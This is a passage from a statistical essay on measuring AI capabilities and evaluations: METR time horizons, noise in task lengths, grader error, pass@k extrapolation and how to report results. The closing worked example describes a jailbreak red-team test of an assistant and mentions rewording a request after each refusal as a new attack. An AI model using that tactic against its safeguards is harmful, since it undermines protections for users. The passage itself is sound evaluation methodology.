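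Nguyen and Fithian's two models predicted held-out results better than a logistic baseline on all 12 of their measures, with most of the improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These tests can't detect noise in the task lengths, because the lengths of the held-out tasks are noisy too. The blurred curve is therefore the best available predictor of held-out results, and a corrected curve would score worse. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume human time is measured well, but for 29% of the tasks that time is an expert's estimate. Noise of a constant size would tend to flatten the whole curve, so it is not an obvious explanation for the flat region. Noise could be part of the explanation if lengths between 2 and 30 minutes are noisier than others.

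Barry tried four non-parametric methods and applied SIMEX to one of them, LOESS. LOESS estimates the success rate at each length from a straight line fitted to the nearest half of the data. For Opus 4.6, the corrected 80% horizon was 1 hour 23 minutes, an increase of 23%. But Barry could not compute a corrected 50% horizon, because some of the curves never fell to 50% after he added noise.

Some LOESS curves never cross 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so moving a few failures to shorter lengths can leave the success rate on the longest tasks above 50%. A logistic curve always crosses 50% somewhere, even if that is beyond the longest task, so it gives a time horizon even when the data contain little information about it. Discarding the LOESS curves that don't cross would bias the result downwards, because those are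 the cases with the longest horizons.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Noise in the lengths is also part of a disagreement on LessWrong over what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on its log length plus a deviation of its own. This allows two definitions:

- The *typical* 80% horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length.
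- The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

At 80% success, the marginal horizon is shorter than the horizon for a typical task. Suppose that at some length a model solves typical tasks, which make up half the total, 80% of the time, an easier quarter 98% of the time, and a harder quarter 20% of the time. Its average success rate is just under 70%, so the average reaches 80% only at a shorter length. The average falls because success on an easier task can exceed 80% by at most 20 percentage points, while success on a harder one can fall short by up to 80. At 50% success, the effects of easier and harder tasks cancel out, and both definitions give the same horizon.

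Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figures were closer to the typical horizon and about ten times too high. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

Kwa and Barry accepted the marginal definition but replied that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its logistic curve to every attempt at every task, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Kwa noted that for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical figure of about 110 minutes and his marginal one of about 5. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, though he doubted that it measures the marginal one either. Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument here, because a curve fitted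 to all tasks estimates their average success rate, which is the marginal definition, except that it uses listed lengths and a logistic shape.

That leaves the gap between 42 minutes and 5. Barry suggested that noise in the guessed lengths was responsible. Moss treats every listed length as exact, so his deviations combine two things:

variance of deviations = variance in real difficulty + variance of length noise

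With one listed length per task, only the sum of the noise and difficulty variances can be identified, as with the variance of 25 at the start. Counting the noise as difficulty makes the estimated marginal horizon too short. Barry's Bayesian model treated guessed and measured lengths separately and computed horizons using only tasks with measured lengths. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

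However, the noise Barry estimated seems too small to explain most of the gap. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 5 hours. If the deviations are normal, they must have a variance of about 20 on the log scale to give an 80% horizon of 5 minutes. Subtracting a variance of 1.1 for the noise in a guess would lengthen the 80% horizon by only about 10%. A more likely cause is the assumption that deviations are equally large at every task length. Moss noticed a cluster of very short tasks that were far easier than their lengths suggested, and fitting a single variance to all tasks could apply the spread of these short tasks to the long ones. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread change with length, which avoids this problem.

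Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's tracker, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But METR may have the wrong length for some of these tasks, and the results alone can't show which.

### The human times that would settle it

Two human times per task would be enough to identify the shape of the noise, by the same argument as for repeated scores. On a log scale, each time is the true log length plus an error. The data would have to meet these conditions:

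- Different people complete each task, working separately, and METR records each person's time instead of only the average.
- METR assigns people to tasks at random, so that the fastest don't get the hardest ones.
- Everyone can continue until they finish. A time limit hides the upper tail of the noise, which is the part that appears to be heavy.
- The errors have the same distribution for short and long tasks. If they don't, Hu and Schennach's method needs a third measurement, and a guess made before anyone attempted the task could serve.
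- People complete a random sample of the tasks that now have only guesses, including long ones. Otherwise the noise in those guesses remains an extrapolation from easier tasks.

METR's existing data partly meet the first condition for shorter tasks, many of which have two or three successful times. Only five of the tasks of 8 hours or more have measured lengths, which is too few to estimate a distribution. If the listed lengths are roughly right, two successful attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 416 hours of skilled work, and more if some people fail. Even then, METR would have to assume the errors average zero, because two contractors who lack the same background knowledge will both be slow.

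## Choosing a method, checking it and reporting the result

The choice of method depends mainly on what evaluators have measured more than once. The table assumes that they have already defined the target in writing:

| Data in hand | What they identify | Method | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per model | Only the total variance, of which any share could be noise | Bounds based on outside knowledge | The outside figure applies to this test |
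| Two repeats per model | The variance of the redrawn noise; with full independence, also its shape, up to a constant shift | Covariance; Kotlarski's formula | No error recurs in both repeats |
| n attempts per task | pass@k for k up to n; usually only a range beyond that | Unbiased estimator; maximum likelihood; bounds | Attempts are independent, with a fixed chance of success |
| Three graders, no answer key | The true rate and each grader's error rates | Three-grader equations; Dawid and Skene's algorithm | The graders' errors are conditionally independent |
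| A random audited sample | The true rate, however the grader errs | Tuned prediction-powered inference | The trusted labels are correct |
| A noisy predictor, such as task length | The corrected curve, if the size of the noise is known | SIMEX; regression calibration | The noise has the assumed size and is classical |

Evaluators with one score per task should usually collect repeat runs before trying a more elaborate method. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task, followed by a calculation of how much further runs would help. On the code benchmark it studies, further runs could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model, so the remaining budget was better spent on new tasks. Wang's comparisons on SWE-bench Verified favour more runs per task, because randomness in the answers caused most of the noise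 there.

Regression calibration replaces each noisy value of the predictor with an estimate of the true value. The analyst learns to make this estimate from a subsample with repeated or better measurements, such as tasks on which several people have been timed. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* calls it the most popular correction in nutrition research, where the noisy predictor is what people say they eat. The review advises adding sensitivity analyses whenever the better measurement is also imperfect, as human task times are.

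### When to assume a shape

A wrong parametric model can be more accurate than a flexible one when data are scarce. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, simulate a clinical trial with 500 patients and estimate the treatment's effect. One model wrongly assumes that the patients' underlying risk stays constant over time, while the Cox model makes no assumption about how it changes. The wrong model's estimates are biased by about 10%, but they vary less between simulated trials, and their mean squared error is about 6% lower. With four times as many patients, the variance would fall to a quarter but the bias would stay the same, so the wrong model's mean squared error would be about 25% higher than the Cox model's.

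The choice of method also depends on what evaluators want to know. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (Kim and Sen, 2026) studies scores with normal noise of known size. Without assuming a shape for the latent distribution, maximum likelihood can estimate the individual latent values almost as well as if that distribution were known. But its estimate of the distribution improves only logarithmically with more data. Evaluators can therefore avoid assuming a shape if they want better estimates of each model's ability, but they probably need to assume one to learn whether abilities form clusters.

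Kim and Sen propose a compromise for the second case. They require the latent distribution to be a mixture of normal curves of a given width, but allow any number of curves in any position. This rules out isolated spikes, and the error falls like a power of the number of scores. The scores don't determine a unique width, because a wide normal curve is a mixture of narrower ones. Kim and Sen therefore estimate the largest width that fits. They also provide a test of whether a single normal curve is enough. With only twenty models, the test would have little power, so failing to reject the normal curve would be weak evidence for it.

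Past performance can also justify using a parametric family. For example, it justifies using Kazdan and colleagues' beta forecasts for benchmarks and numbers of attempts similar to those they tested.

The remaining reason to use a parametric model is that the identified set cannot answer the question. If a developer can run only 64 attempts per task but needs to know what happens after 100,000, getting a single figure requires a further assumption. A good fit to the observed counts does not test the part of the distribution that determines the extrapolation, although analysts often cite such a fit to defend the assumption.

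Singh and Singh construct a pair of success-rate distributions that demonstrate this. One is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other has the density

1 + 0.8 P₆₅(2p − 1)

where P₆₅ is a Legendre polynomial, a curve that ripples around zero. The ripples cancel in every average that 64 attempts can reveal, so both distributions give exactly the same distribution of pass counts. Any test of fit therefore rejects both equally often, whatever the number of tasks. Their formulas put the shares of unsolved tasks within about 1% of each other after 1,000 attempts, but after 100,000 attempts one share is more than four times the other. Holding back some of the 64 attempts for checking would not help, because both distributions also predict the same results for those.

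### Checking the analysis

Simulation shows whether a method can recover an answer that the analyst already knows. Morris and colleagues set out a plan for such studies, which an evaluator could apply as follows:

1. State the aim, such as finding out whether two repeats of 60 tasks are enough to estimate the skew of the noise.
2. Generate data with the planned numbers of tasks and repeats. Use several kinds of noise, including some that break the method's assumptions, such as an error that recurs in both repeats.
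3. Record the true value of the target in each case.
4. Analyse each data set exactly as the real one, including the choice of tuning values, without using the truth.
5. Report the bias, the spread of the estimates, the coverage of the intervals and how often the method failed to give an answer.

About 1,900 simulated data sets are enough to estimate a coverage near 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point. Coverage alone can hide bias. In the clinical example, the wrong model's intervals still contained the truth 96% of the time because its standard errors were also too large. Evaluators should also vary the number of tasks, because a constant bias lowers coverage more as intervals get narrower. Simulation can show how much harm each kind of noise would do, but it can't identify which kind is present in the real data.

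An evaluator can check a noise estimate against real data by using it to predict held-out repeat runs. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. Suppose a judge's first two runs agree on 90% of pass/fail decisions. If the runs are independent and each submission has its own fixed chance of passing, all four runs should agree on between 80.5% and 82.5% of submissions. But if the software returned stored copies of the first two verdicts for runs three and four, agreement among all four would stay at 90%. With 52 submissions, there is a more than 98% chance that independent later runs would break at least one earlier agreement, so the evaluator would probably notice that something was wrong.

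If the software instead returned one stored verdict all four times, the judge would look perfectly consistent and the check would pass. It would also pass if the judge made the same mistake in every run. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* acknowledges a similar gap in its own checks, which can't detect a dependence that stays constant across runs. Evaluators should therefore check the software's logs, as well as the scores, for stored responses.

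Adding a fourth grader makes it possible to test the assumption of conditional independence. With three graders, even a wrong model can fit the verdicts perfectly. With four, there are 15 free frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six degrees of freedom for checking the model's fit. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested how well this check works by simulating 504,000 data sets from four medical tests, two of which had correlated results among people with the disease.

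The standard checks detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of the data sets. But they identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and in 50% to 65% of the data sets they wrongly identified the other two tests as the correlated pair. The correlations were 0.5 or 0.9, and weaker ones would be harder to detect. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, also found that measures of fit could hardly distinguish between different forms of dependence. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to audit some outputs, but it doesn't reliably show how to repair the model. A model that assumes independent errors can also fit well when four graders all respond to the same misleading feature.

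According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. The toxicity data are a counterexample, at least for the overall rate, because GPT-4's uncorrected rate was closer to the experts' rate than the three-grader estimate was.

Evaluators can also relax each assumption and record how much the result changes. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) defines the *breakdown point* as how far an assumption can be relaxed before the conclusion no longer holds. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) applies the idea to several assumptions at once, because two small violations can together overturn a conclusion that would survive either one alone.

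*Probabilistic bias analysis* gives a distribution of answers instead of a limit. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, a study of people who inject drugs in Vancouver, drew a sensitivity and a specificity from distributions centred on 84% and 87%, used them to correct the data, refitted its model, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The distributions came from a sample in Toronto, so the resulting interval depends on error rates being similar in both cities. An evaluator who uses a grader's error rates from another model makes the same kind of assumption. Neither method can reveal a problem with an assumption that the analyst didn't think to relax.

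### Separating estimates, ranges and forecasts

Many evaluations report no uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results in evaluations of hiring systems were single figures with no measure of variability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators list the sources of uncertainty they considered, the ones they left out and the assumptions behind their error bars. This list is useful, but a reader could still mistake a forecast for a measurement.

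Singh and Singh's reporting rule addresses this by separating three kinds of result:

- A *direct estimate* of pass@k uses at least k attempts at each task. The evaluators should keep the whole procedure fixed, because a new prompt or scoring program changes the quantity being measured.
- For larger k, evaluators should state the exact target and the sampling design, then give the identified set or a confidence region that doesn't assume a shape.
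- They should label any parametric forecast as dependent on its model, and report how well the model predicted held-out attempts.

The confidence region can be much wider than the identified set. For the larger Llama model on MATH, data from unlimited tasks with 16 attempts each would show that the failure rate at 1,000 attempts is at most 7.6%. In simulations with 128 tasks and a true rate of 3.1%, Singh and Singh's simple 95% interval had a median upper limit of 27.5%. That interval uses only the number of tasks with no success, so a better method could give a narrower one.

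The rule also applies outside pass@k. A rate based on a random audit is a direct estimate, limits on a grader's error rates give a range, and the three-grader method gives an estimate that depends on a statistical model. Stating the exact target matters in all these cases because researchers sometimes change the target to one their data can identify, as *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) observes. Reporting pass@16 instead of pass@1000 is reasonable if the report states the change and the decision concerns 16 attempts.

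### An example report

Suppose a developer has eight candidate versions of an assistant and wants to release the safest. It tests each version on its own random set of 500 jailbreak requests, with ten attempts per request. The best version gives at least one harmful response to 2.0% of its requests. The developer shouldn't report this figure, because if all eight versions had a true rate of 3%, the lowest of the eight scores would average about 2.0%.

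The developer therefore re-runs the winning version on 2,000 fresh requests, again with ten attempts each. It decides beforehand to release the version only if the upper confidence limit is below 6%. It also decides not to test the runner-up if the winner fails, because testing versions until one passes would reintroduce the selection bias.

An automated grader flags at least one response to 160 of the 2,000 requests. Experts read all ten responses to each of these, and to 400 randomly chosen requests from the other 1,840. They find 180 harmful responses, spread over 60 of the flagged requests, and none among the 400. The report could then read:

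| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of jailbreak requests that get at least one harmful response in ten attempts, for requests like those in the previous model's logs |
| What was repeated | Requests and responses, both drawn afresh after the version was chosen; the assistant's settings and the expert panel stayed the same |
| Direct estimate, ten attempts | 3.0%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 5.0% |
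| Range without an assumed shape, 1,000 attempts | 2.2% to 99.4% |
| Forecast from a beta distribution, 1,000 attempts | 8%, with no check beyond ten attempts |
| Assumptions | Future requests resemble the logs; expert labels are correct; for 1,000 attempts, each request also has a fixed risk and its attempts are independent |
| Decision | Release with a limit of ten attempts per request; the data don't support release without a limit |

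About one percentage point of the direct estimate's upper limit allows for harmful responses among the unflagged requests. The forecast uses a beta distribution that matches the 3.0% figure and the share of all responses that were harmful, 0.9%. The developer could check the distribution by fitting it to five attempts per request and predicting the results of the other five, but success would be weak evidence that the forecast is accurate for 1,000 attempts.

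Based on the breakdown points, the assumption that future requests won't include new kinds of attack needs the most attention. The upper limit of 5.0% rises to 6% if just over 1% of future requests use a new kind of attack that always works. Without such attacks, it reaches 6% only if the experts miss one in six of the requests that produced harm. If they miss 10%, the developer can tolerate new attacks in only about 0.5% of future requests.

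The test did not cover new attacks such as rewording a request after each refusal. The decision is therefore much more sensitive to changes in how people attack the model than to the experts' errors. The developer would gain more from testing new attacks and watching for them after release than from having a second panel check the labels.
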